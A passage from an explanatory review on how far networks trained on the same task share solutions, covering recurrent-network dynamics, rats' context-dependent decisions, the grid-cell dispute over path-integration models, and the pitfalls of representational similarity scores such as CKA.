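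In *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic*, Murray (2025) found a similar variety in a task that sounds even simpler. The network received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and had to indicate whether their sum was divisible by 3. Some of the networks used a phase code, which stores information in the timing of an oscillation. The network's state moved around a loop, each number shifted it forwards or backwards by a fixed amount, and its final position relative to an undisturbed cycle gave the remainder. Neuroscientists have observed phase codes in brains. Earlier modellers had obtained them in networks by building in a preference for oscillations, but Murray's networks had no such preference.

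Other networks in the same study had fixed points arranged in a hexagon, and each number rotated the state around it. Some had fixed points in a grid or along a line, and one had a fast oscillation whose final states formed nine clusters instead of three. The 90 networks in the study had different activation functions, time constants and noise levels, which may explain some of the variety, but the task did not require a phase code.

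Networks trained on the same task sometimes share one part of a solution but differ in another. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms of different speeds. In every network, the slowest rhythm relied on a distinct group of neurons. The networks differed in how the three faster rhythms shared neurons and in the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms. A researcher who compared only a few of these networks could easily mistake a feature that varies for one that they all share.

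Nobody knows in advance which tasks will have several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* conjectures that the tasks in the 2019 survey produced more agreement because they required an informative output at every moment, whereas its own tasks required one only at the end of a trial. In support, it reports that networks trained on the running-total task differed only in degree. The arithmetic task also fits the conjecture, since its training error counted only the last three time steps. But an informative output at every moment does not seem necessary for agreement. In the MemoryPro task, a network sees an angle, waits, and reports the angle only when a cue disappears. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, all 40 networks trained on this task in the standard way learned to store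 the angle on a ring of fixed points.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Agreement of this kind could come from the task or from a preference in the training. The same study separated the two by changing the training so that it penalised the usual answer. It first trained a reference network normally, then trained a second with the loss

task error + λ × S

where S measures how much of the reference network's activity a linear regression can predict from the second network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation of S leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that give the same answers must have that in common. A third network then incurs a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

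On the running-total task, the standard networks all had the familiar line attractors, whatever their starting weights. The penalised networks oscillated instead, and their fixed points were unstable and did not directly hold the total. On the 3-bit task, the standard networks had the usual eight stable fixed points, at the corners of a cube. The first penalised network had no fixed points that held any of the eight memories. The second had an unstable fixed point at each corner. On MemoryPro, the first penalised network kept the angle in a rotating pattern of activity, so the direction that encoded it changed from moment to moment.

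These networks count strongly against the claim that memory tasks require stable fixed points. A strict enough limit on error might still rule them out, because their outputs on the 3-bit task were slightly imperfect and the standard networks usually did better under the training conditions. But which solution is better depends on the test. With very noisy inputs, one penalised network beat the standard ones on both the running-total and 3-bit tasks, and another beat them on MemoryPro when the delay was also long.

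Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, examined a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its activity x and output y follow

dx/dt = −x + W x + b u(t), y = c · x

where u(t) is the input, W holds the recurrent weights, and b and c are the input and output weights. The network performs the task perfectly if

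c · e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the factor by which the network multiplies the stimulus between input and output. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights, and the task imposes only this one equation on them, so it leaves an enormous range of solutions.

Gradient descent nevertheless finds only a narrow class of solutions. Starting from small weights, it reaches a solution close to the one with the smallest weights. In that solution, a single pattern of activity holds the stimulus throughout the delay and decays very slowly, much like a line attractor. The solutions that best keep activity low are very different. The network can pass the stimulus along a chain of patterns and amplify it just before the output, so that the network is nearly silent for most of the delay. Total activity must be at least τ/N for a network of N units, and a long chain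 comes within a constant factor of that limit.

Low activity makes a network more sensitive to noise. Let x(t) now be the activity after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) be the sensitivity of the final output to a small disturbance at time t. Because the network is linear, x(t) · q(t) gives the final output whichever moment in the delay one starts from, and the task requires that output to be 1. The lengths of the two vectors must therefore multiply to at least 1 at every moment. Squaring the lengths and adding them up over time gives

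E_x × E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total activity and E_q the total sensitivity. Halving the activity at this limit doubles the sensitivity to noise.

Qian and Pehlevan found similar trade-offs in nonlinear networks. With a strong penalty on large weights, the networks stored a two-valued stimulus in separate stable fixed points. When the penalty on activity became strong enough relative to the one on weights, brief, precisely timed bursts of activity replaced those fixed points, even though the task was the same. They also trained networks to reproduce one summary signal from recordings of mouse motor cortex. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate emphasis on low activity best matched other features of the recordings. The preference for small weights that comes with standard training therefore did not produce the best match to those features.

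### Rats that solve the same task differently

Experiments on animals can directly test whether agreement among trained networks carries over to another kind of system. Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the dots task. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard pulses from its left or right, each at a high or low pitch. Depending on a cue, it had to respond based on either which side had more pulses or which pitch was more common, and ignore the other feature.

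The lasting effect of a pulse on the decision is again s · i, where i is the push from the pulse and s is the selection vector. Location pulses, for example, must have more effect when location is relevant (subscript 1) than when it is irrelevant (subscript 2). The researchers rewrote the difference as

s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · (i₁ − i₂) + (s₁ − s₂) · ī

where s̄ and ī are averages over the two contexts. The first term on the right comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. The change in the input has a direct part, along the line attractor, and an indirect part at right angles to it. Provided that the line attractor points the same way in both contexts, every network that performs the task by accumulating evidence along it must use some mixture of a changing selection vector, a direct input change and an indirect one.

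Most of the 1,000 networks that the team trained by backpropagation relied almost entirely on the selection vector, but the rats were more varied. A direct input change affects the decision signal at once, whereas the other two mechanisms take effect only as the activity settles back onto the line. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each rat relied on direct input changes from how quickly the two contexts diverged after a pulse. The seven rats they recorded from all performed the task well but differed greatly in this reliance. A single rat could even use a fast mechanism for location and a slow one for pitch.

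These differences also predicted behaviour. If the contexts diverge slowly, a pulse that arrives just before the decision has little time to become more influential in one context than in the other, so context should matter less for late pulses than for early ones. If they diverge at once, context should matter equally for both. Across the seven rats and two features, the neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73, with the sign the theory predicted. The team used pulses from the first half of the sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so the same random fluctuations are unlikely to have produced both. The test cannot distinguish a changing selection vector from an indirect input change, so it doesn't show which of these the slower rats used.

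Anyone who inferred the rats' mechanism from the 1,000 networks would have expected much more uniformity than the animals showed. Large AI models might tend toward the same solutions as the networks because gradient descent trains them too, but that argument would rest on the training rather than the task. It would also require evidence that the tendency holds across architectures, but on the Ready-Set-Go task, adding gates to a recurrent network was enough to change the most common solution.

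### Which level of description can transfer

Weights are the least promising level of comparison. They differ between networks with the same architecture and task, and more so as the task gets harder. Geometry is not much better, because it depends on choices such as the activation function, which may differ between a small network and a large model.

Of the three, dynamics are the best candidate for something the task determines. On some tasks, fixed points are much the same across architectures, sizes and random starting weights. A researcher could reasonably expect another recurrent network, trained by ordinary gradient descent on the 3-bit task, to have eight stable fixed points. The penalised networks show that this expectation depends on the training as well as the task. It would not extend to timing or modular arithmetic. The fixed points also have no immediate counterpart in a transformer,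 which does not carry a single hidden state from one token to the next.

The penalised and standard networks still shared only the activity they needed to give the right answers, which gives some idea of what a task fixes. On the 3-bit task, the penalised networks' activity no longer formed a cube in the directions in which it varied most. It still formed one in the directions that drove the output, because the eight correct answers themselves lie at the corners of a cube. On MemoryPro, a linear regression could still predict part of the standard networks' activity from that of the penalised ones, until the researchers removed the part that drove the output.

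A claim about what a task requires applies to any system that performs the task. For example, a system that reports three remembered bits must have access to all three when it answers. But a researcher can work that out without training a network. The reason to study a small network is to learn something more specific, such as how it stores the bits, and the task often allows several ways of doing that.

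## The dispute over grid cells in trained networks

A trained network may resemble the brain for reasons other than the task it was trained on. The best-known test of whether the task produces the resemblance concerns grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. From 2018, several teams reported that networks trained to track their position developed similar units without being fitted to neural recordings. In 2022, other researchers trained thousands of such networks and concluded that the resemblance came mainly from how the earlier teams had defined the networks' outputs.

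### Grid cells and path integration

Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers usually call this pattern hexagonal, because each location has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire at one or several locations. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are offset from one another, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has only a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

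Path integration means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why grid cells would suit this task. When the animal takes a step north, activity in a module has to move from the current cell to the one whose lattice lies a step further north, and this rule is the same everywhere in the room. One module gives the same signal at every corner of its lattice, but several modules with different spacings can together distinguish a very large number of places. Dorrell and Whittington also cite an experiment in which disrupting grid cells in mice, while leaving other spatial cells intact, impaired path integration.

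Researchers already had good reasons to connect grid cells with path integration. The trained networks seemed to show that learning path integration is enough to produce grid cells, which is a stronger claim.

### The first reports

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates at each step, given its speed and direction. Some units became active at regularly spaced locations. Others responded along walls or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal neurons do. However, the grid patterns depended on the shape of the arena and were usually rectangular in a square one, where real grid cells typically keep their triangular pattern. Cueva and Wei reported that grid-like units appeared only when they added noise to the network and penalised high activity.

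Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published a similar result the same year. They trained a gated recurrent network to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response around one location. Grid-like units appeared in a layer between the recurrent units and the outputs. During training, the team randomly silenced half the units in that layer, a technique called dropout.

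Banino's team wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", and DeepMind (2018) called the units "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells. In The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*, Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a model "coming from a totally different perspective" had reached the same pattern.

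### Why the grids are hexagonal

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation of grid cells in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), where they also criticised both of the 2018 results. They pointed out that Cueva and Wei's grids were square, and found that Banino's units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise.

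The theory leaves out movement. It asks what pattern of activity a unit should have if a linear readout is to reproduce the target place cells as accurately as possible. Let g list the unit's activity at every location, and let P be a table of the place cells' activity at those locations. The best g minimises

‖P − g gᵀ P‖² + σ(g), with gᵀ g = 1

where σ(g) is a penalty on negative activity. The first term is smallest when g is the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the place cells' activity. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the candidates are waves across the floor, and the best wavelength is the one that is strongest in the place cells' own responses.

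If the simulated place cells have bell-shaped responses, no wavelength dominates, because the strongest component is a flat pattern. One wavelength does dominate if each cell instead has a centre-surround response, meaning that it is active near its location and suppressed in a ring around it. Waves of that length are equally good in every direction, but the penalty on negative activity favours combinations of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

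Sorscher and colleagues tested this in three kinds of network. When the target place cells were broad and had no surround, all three learned square grids. Centre-surround targets gave irregular patterns, which became hexagonal when the researchers also prevented negative activity. One of the three, a feedforward network, received place-cell activity and had no movements to add up, but it also developed hexagonal grids. Path integration therefore cannot be what makes the grids hexagonal. The researchers cited an earlier network of this type as proof that a network can have grid cells without doing path integration.

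### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, output targets and random starting weights. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

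Nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, and only about 10 percent of those developed grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). These shares depend on which settings the team included. It concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a broader search would probably have found fewer. The more informative result is which output targets produced grids:

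| Target output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Bell-shaped place cells | No |
| Centre-surround place cells, difference of Gaussians | Rarely, in a narrow range |
| Centre-surround place cells, difference of softmaxes | Often, but sensitive to width |
| Centre-surround place cells with varied widths and several locations each | No |

Both kinds of centre-surround target in the middle of the table subtract a wide bell curve from a narrow one. Sorscher's papers described a difference of Gaussians, in which the two curves have the same height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales a set of numbers to add up to 1, so the two curves have roughly the same total instead of the same height.

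This seemingly minor difference decides whether a wavelength stands out. In one dimension, with curves of width 1 and 2, the strength of a wave of frequency k is proportional to

- e^(−k²/2) − 2e^(−2k²) if the heights are equal;
- e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²) if the totals are equal.

With equal heights, the value is −1 at k = 0, which is the flat pattern, and at most 0.38 at every other frequency, so the flat pattern dominates. With equal totals, the flat pattern cancels out and the strongest wave has a frequency of about 0.96. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height targets that the papers described, no grids appeared.

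The team also kept the widths of the two Gaussians fixed at favourable values and varied their heights within the range in which the theory predicts grids. Of 1,086 runs, only one did as well as runs with softmax targets, and two repeats of it with different starting weights did not. The width of the simulated place cells determined the spacing of the grid, and almost every network had a single spacing, whereas animals have several. When the team made the targets more like real place cells, with varied widths and several locations each, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

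Many trained networks tracked position without grid units, which refutes the claim that path integration requires such units, at least for artificial networks in a small room. Path integration may still help produce grid cells in the brain.

### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues posted a reply in November 2022, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in detail in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). According to the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues read the 2022 paper as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory had already explained that paper's results. They also argued that bell-shaped targets could produce grids with the right settings, and that the softmax targets worked reliably across a range of widths.

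Schaeffer and colleagues responded that the earlier papers had credited path integration with a result that came from the choice of targets. They did not object to tuning itself. The new code for bell-shaped targets produced square lattices in a more complex network similar to Banino's. The lattices disappeared when the critics reduced dropout or changed the learning rate or training algorithm, although the networks still tracked position well.

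The critics also disputed the claim about target widths. The reply had tested softmax targets between 11 and 13 centimetres wide. The critics tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that the grids were still highly sensitive to width, even in networks as large as those in the reply. They also found that preventing negative activity raised scores for square symmetry more than for hexagonal symmetry, contrary to the theory.

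In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues take a position closer to their critics' than the tone of the exchange suggests. They call centre-surround outputs and nonnegative activity essential, and defend them as simple, biologically plausible constraints. They add that training on place cells is a way to explore possible networks, not a model of how grid cells develop. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) credits their work with clarifying the earlier controversy.

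The critics are right that the task alone does not produce grid cells, and Sorscher's experiments support them. Whether the added constraints are realistic is a separate question. Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for fine-tuning rules out the models, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see the centre-surround targets as a more serious problem, since bell-shaped curves fit real place cells better.

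### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington advance the dispute in their review by examining which features of grid cells path integration explains. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas the lattices in a real module are aligned. In several models, adding path integration aligned them. This fits the account of how a module tracks position, since a single rule can update the module's activity for each step only if the cells' lattices are shifted copies of one another.

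The reviewers also calculated which nonnegative codes are best when neurons are scarce:

| Objective | Encoding position only | Encoding position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several locations each | Several grid modules |

The nonlinear objective favours codes that separate the places most easily confused because, unlike a linear objective, it stops rewarding a code for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. When there are more neurons than places to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So even on this more favourable account, grid cells depend on the objective and the number of neurons as well as on path integration.

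Schaeffer, Fiete and others have since trained networks that develop several modules without any place-cell targets. Their training combines path integration with other objectives, such as keeping the codes for different places distinct. Dorrell and Whittington count this as strong support for their view. But the extra objectives are also modelling choices and need the same scrutiny as the earlier targets.

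Trained networks also seem to update their position differently from the brain. Dorrell and Whittington report two studies, by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, in which standard recurrent networks could still path-integrate without their grid units. Units that responded in parallel bands seemed to do the path integration. A 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues explains that these networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, then build the grid units from the bands because the training objective favours grids. In the brain, the measured connections fit a mechanism that relies on grid cells and on cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement.

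These findings are hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment by Sorscher and colleagues. Removing the most grid-like units greatly increased position errors, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. They measured position from the network's place-cell outputs, so removing grid units may have damaged the readout of position more than the tracking of it. That would not explain why removing the least grid-like units had so little effect, if these included the band-like units.

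### Choosing the settings after seeing the result

A modeller who already knows what the brain's cells look like can keep adjusting a network until similar units appear. Suppose a tenth of all configurations would produce grid-like units even if the task did not demand them. A modeller who tries 20 independent configurations then has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one match. Reporting that match should multiply the odds that the task demands grid cells by at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, made a similar point in comments to the McGovern Institute, contrasting prediction with the less powerful "postdiction" of a known result.

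Schaeffer and colleagues inferred such selection from the published code and the narrow range of settings that worked, not from a record of everything the earlier teams had tried. The calculation also assumes that the modeller has no independent reason to choose the successful settings. There is a reason to require nonnegative activity, since neurons cannot fire at negative rates, but the support for centre-surround targets is much weaker.

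A match on a feature nobody tuned for would be stronger evidence, provided it did not follow from the features already matched. For example, it adds little that stable activity patterns in both Sorscher's networks and grid cells are arranged roughly in a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), because a module of shifted, aligned grids would produce one anyway. Hand-designed models of grid cells have a better record. Experiments later confirmed their prediction that relationships between pairs of cells would persist across environments and behavioural states.

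The dispute also affects how specific a prediction about another system can be. Schaeffer and colleagues expect networks that solve the same difficult problem to share abstract variables, but not to have individual units that respond the same way. If an AI model has to keep track of position, researchers can reasonably look for position in its activity, but the path-integration networks give them little reason to expect hexagonal grids.

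To let readers judge how much a match is worth, a study should report:

- every configuration tried, including abandoned ones, and how the researchers chose them;
- the share that learned the task, and the share of those that showed the match;
- the criterion for a match, how many units in each network met it, and how often smoothed noise or an untrained network would meet it;
- results for several random starting weights under each setting;
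- the exact targets and losses in the code, since a difference of softmaxes gave grids where the published formula did not;
- what happens to both the match and task performance when each important choice is changed;
- whether the same targets produce the match in a network that does not perform the task;
- the evidence for each necessary choice, apart from the match itself;
- which features of the brain data the researchers knew beforehand, and which they predicted.

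## What similarity scores measure and what they miss

Researchers can recognise a grid cell from its firing pattern alone, but most neurons have no such distinctive pattern. To compare populations of units and neurons, researchers usually compute a similarity score, a number for how alike two systems' activity is when both receive the same inputs. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 versions of this score from 14 software packages. Every version ignores some differences between the systems, so a high score is evidence of a shared representation only if the ignored differences don't matter.

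### The main scores

Let X be a table of one system's activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the other system. For a recurrent network, each row usually holds the activity at one moment of one kind of trial. Corresponding rows of X and Y must represent the same input, but the systems can have different numbers of units. The researcher first subtracts the mean from every column, so adding a constant to a unit's activity doesn't change the score. In the formulas below, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of table A.

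Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares how the two systems arrange the inputs as near or far from one another. For each system, it builds a table D of the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, such as the distance between the two patterns of activity, or 1 minus their correlation. The score is the correlation between the two tables:

RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y)

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses similarities instead. In the usual version, linear CKA, researchers measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying each unit's responses to them and adding up the products. The table XXᵀ holds these sums for every pair of inputs. Comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ gives a score between 0 and 1:

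CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

One version of RSA is mathematically equivalent to linear CKA. With two other common versions, Cloos and colleagues found that a high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other.

The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one system's cloud of points to lie as close as possible to the other's. With both tables rescaled to size 1, the squared distance is

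min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2 NBS, where NBS = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and NBS stands for normalised Bures similarity. The symbol ‖A‖_* means the sum of A's singular values, which measure how strongly A stretches space in each of its main directions. Cloos and colleagues convert NBS into an angle and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

Procrustes score = 1 − arccos(NBS) / (π/2)

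Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, up to the number k of units in the smaller system. A common score is the average of these correlations:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_k) / k

A popular variant, SVCCA, first drops each system's weakest directions of activity, typically keeping enough to account for 99 percent of the variance.

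Linear predictivity is the share of one system's variance that a linear regression on the other can explain:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where B holds the best regression weights. Predicting X from Y can give a very different result from predicting Y from X. Researchers often test the regression on inputs that they left out of the fit, and penalise large weights.

None of these formulas depends on the order of the rows, as long as it is the same in both tables. They therefore ignore how one state leads to the next, although fixed points and line attractors are defined by exactly that. Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, in 2023 to compare the dynamics themselves. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe the steps:

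1. Join the activity at each moment to the activity at several earlier moments, and keep the main directions of the result. In this longer description, a nonlinear system behaves more like a linear one.
2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next state from the present one, v_(t+1) ≈ A v_t.
3. Rotate one system's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the difference that remains:

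d = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over rotations and reflections. For example, suppose one system has two patterns of activity that shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 of their size at each step. If the other system has the same two rates in different units, d is 0. If both of its patterns shrink to 0.9, no rotation can make the matrices match, and d is 0.4. Huang and colleagues compared the dynamics of their networks by fitting linear rules in this way.

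| Score | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary distances, linear CKA, Procrustes score | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation of either system |
| SVCCA | As CCA, but only within the directions it keeps |
| Linear predictivity without a penalty | Any invertible linear transformation of the predicting system |
| DSA | Rotations and reflections, and approximately any change of shape that preserves the dynamics |

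### A high score with a missing signal

Suppose system X has two units. One carries the direction of motion as +3 or −3, and the other carries a context cue as +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common, so the signals are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. System Y has a single unit that carries only the motion signal. A decoder could read the cue perfectly from X but would perform at chance on Y.

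The scores nevertheless make the two systems look very similar:

- linear CKA = 9² / (√(9² + 1²) × 9) ≈ 0.99
- NBS = 9 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.95
- Procrustes score = 1 − arccos(0.949) / (π/2) ≈ 0.80
- R², predicting X from Y = 1 − 1/10 = 0.90

RSA with squared distances also gives about 0.99. CCA gives 1, because Y has only one unit and the comparison stops after the first pair. Predicting Y from X also gives an R² of 1, so a researcher who ran the regression only in that direction would see no difference between X and Y.

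CKA is so high because it squares the variances, which turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. Cloos and colleagues derived a general version of this result. They considered what happens if a researcher replaces one principal component of a dataset (one of the uncorrelated directions into which its variance divides) with noise of equal variance. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, replacing component k gives approximately

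CKA ≈ 1 − λ_k² / Σλ_i²
NBS ≈ 1 − λ_k / Σλ_i

If Y had an unrelated second signal of variance 1 instead of the cue, CKA would still be 0.99, but NBS would fall to 0.90 and the Procrustes score to 0.71. The Procrustes score is the most sensitive of the three to small losses because the arccosine is steep near 1.

These weightings can mislead because a signal's variance often doesn't reflect its importance to the task. For example, monkey A's prefrontal activity carried a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant.

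### Trained networks and monkey recordings

Cloos and colleagues tested the scores on real data. They trained recurrent networks with three architectures and three activation functions on tasks like the motion-and-colour task, then compared the networks with two sets of monkey recordings, the 2013 prefrontal dataset and one from the frontal eye field during a similar task.

They also computed two baselines for each dataset. For the first, they split the recorded neurons into two groups and compared the groups with each other. A network that matches this baseline is as similar to the recorded neurons as other neurons from the same dataset. For the second, they averaged each neuron's activity over all conditions, which kept its rise and fall during a trial but removed all information about the motion, colour and context. A network that scores below this baseline is less similar to the recordings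 than the averaged data is.

Different scores ranked different networks as most like the brain, and they differed even on whether most of the networks beat the baselines. So a study that reported only one score could have reached a different conclusion with another.

The team then asked how high a score has to be to guarantee that the task information is present. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as the recordings and used gradient ascent to adjust them until the score was close to 1. As the score rose, they measured how well a decoder could read the task variable from the artificial data.

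For the frontal eye field recordings, the decoded variable was whether the monkey had to judge motion or colour. Data optimised for CKA, or for linear regression without a penalty or held-out test, scored close to 1, but the decoder was never nearly as accurate on these data as on the real recordings. Adding penalties and held-out tests to regression did not always solve the problem, because some penalty strengths still allowed scores near 1 when much of the task information was missing.

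No single threshold separated good scores from bad ones. In the prefrontal dataset, a Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for the artificial data to carry most of the context information, but the frontal eye field dataset needed more than 0.8. Within the prefrontal dataset, the required value ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. Optimising two scores at once also showed that a high Procrustes score implies a high CKA, but Procrustes scores can still vary widely when CKA is high.

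These datasets show that a high score can mislead, but not how often it does. The recurrent networks in the comparison were trained only to perform the task, not to maximise their CKA with brain recordings, and a network that performs the dots task must encode the context somewhere. The result is more worrying for models trained to match recordings, and for any argument that infers from the score alone that a particular variable is present.

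### The same scores from differently organised units

A score can also miss how a network divides work among its units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 normally and 20 with an extra loss term that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups classified about 98.5 percent of digits correctly.

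To measure how the units were organised, the researchers treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the stimuli. Units with similar responses lie close together, so specialised units form separate clusters and units with mixed responses form a continuous cloud. The researchers compared the shapes of these arrangements using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which they converted into a similarity score.

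| Measure of similarity to normal networks | Normal networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. But the specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28.2 percent against 31.8 percent. The sets of units they relied on to classify different digits were also more separate, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another.

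CKA and the Procrustes score miss how signals are divided among units, partly because of how the scores are defined. Suppose two units carry signals a and b. Replacing them with units that carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 is a rotation, so both scores between the original and the rotated version are exactly 1, even though each unit now carries a mix of the two signals. A linear readout can undo the rotation without losing information. But the change can matter a great deal if a later stage applies a nonlinear function to each unit, or if a researcher wants to know what happens when one unit is removed.

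Bertram and colleagues found the same insensitivity in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons scored close to the maximum against the full population. DSA also did not distinguish samples with different organisation, because it depends on the whole population's activity. They do not claim that their own measure identifies the circuits that cause behaviour, and the difference in robustness was modest. Their experiment is still good evidence against using a matching CKA to argue that two networks have the same circuit.

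### Few inputs, many units

Unrelated systems can have high scores because the researcher tested too few inputs. With many units and few inputs, each system's activity patterns for different inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ then both have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the systems represent.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the ordinary CKA between two tables of independent random numbers. With n inputs and systems of p and q units, it can be written as

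CKA ≈ √(p / (p + n + 1)) × √(q / (q + n + 1))

If small networks of 256 units and large-model layers of 4,096 units all produced random activity on the same 1,024 inputs, two small networks would have a CKA of about 0.20, a small network and a large layer about 0.40, and two large layers about 0.80. A researcher could easily conclude from these scores that a small network resembles the large model more than it resembles another small network, even though the activity in all of them is unrelated.

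Real units are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller, but Murphy and colleagues found it in human brain data too. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the pictures in the brain data so that the rows no longer matched, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. A corrected version, debiased CKA, was zero for the shuffled data. With the rows in the right order, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI but still zero for MEG, where ordinary CKA had shown an apparent match.

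Searching for the best-matching layer adds a second source of inflation. Comparing every layer of a 24-layer model with every layer of a 32-layer model gives 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance values is higher than a typical one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined how both effects bear on the well-known claim that models trained on images and models trained on text represent the world more alike as they grow. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correcting for chance. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. For unrelated data, the expected value of this score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number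 of inputs, so it does not depend on the number of units. More capable language models shared more close neighbours with the vision models, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry was converging.

Recording too few neurons causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that the usual correction for few inputs leaves CKA too low when researchers record only a sample of neurons. On average, the estimate is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

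1 / √[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

where Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two populations. The effective dimensionality γ is (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which equals the number of components if they all have the same variance and is close to 1 if a single component dominates. For two identical populations with an effective dimensionality of 100 and 100 neurons sampled from each, the estimate would be about 0.50 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for both inputs and neurons. Without it, a researcher could mistake a difference in dimensionality between brain areas for a difference in how well a model matches them.

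### What the scores do capture

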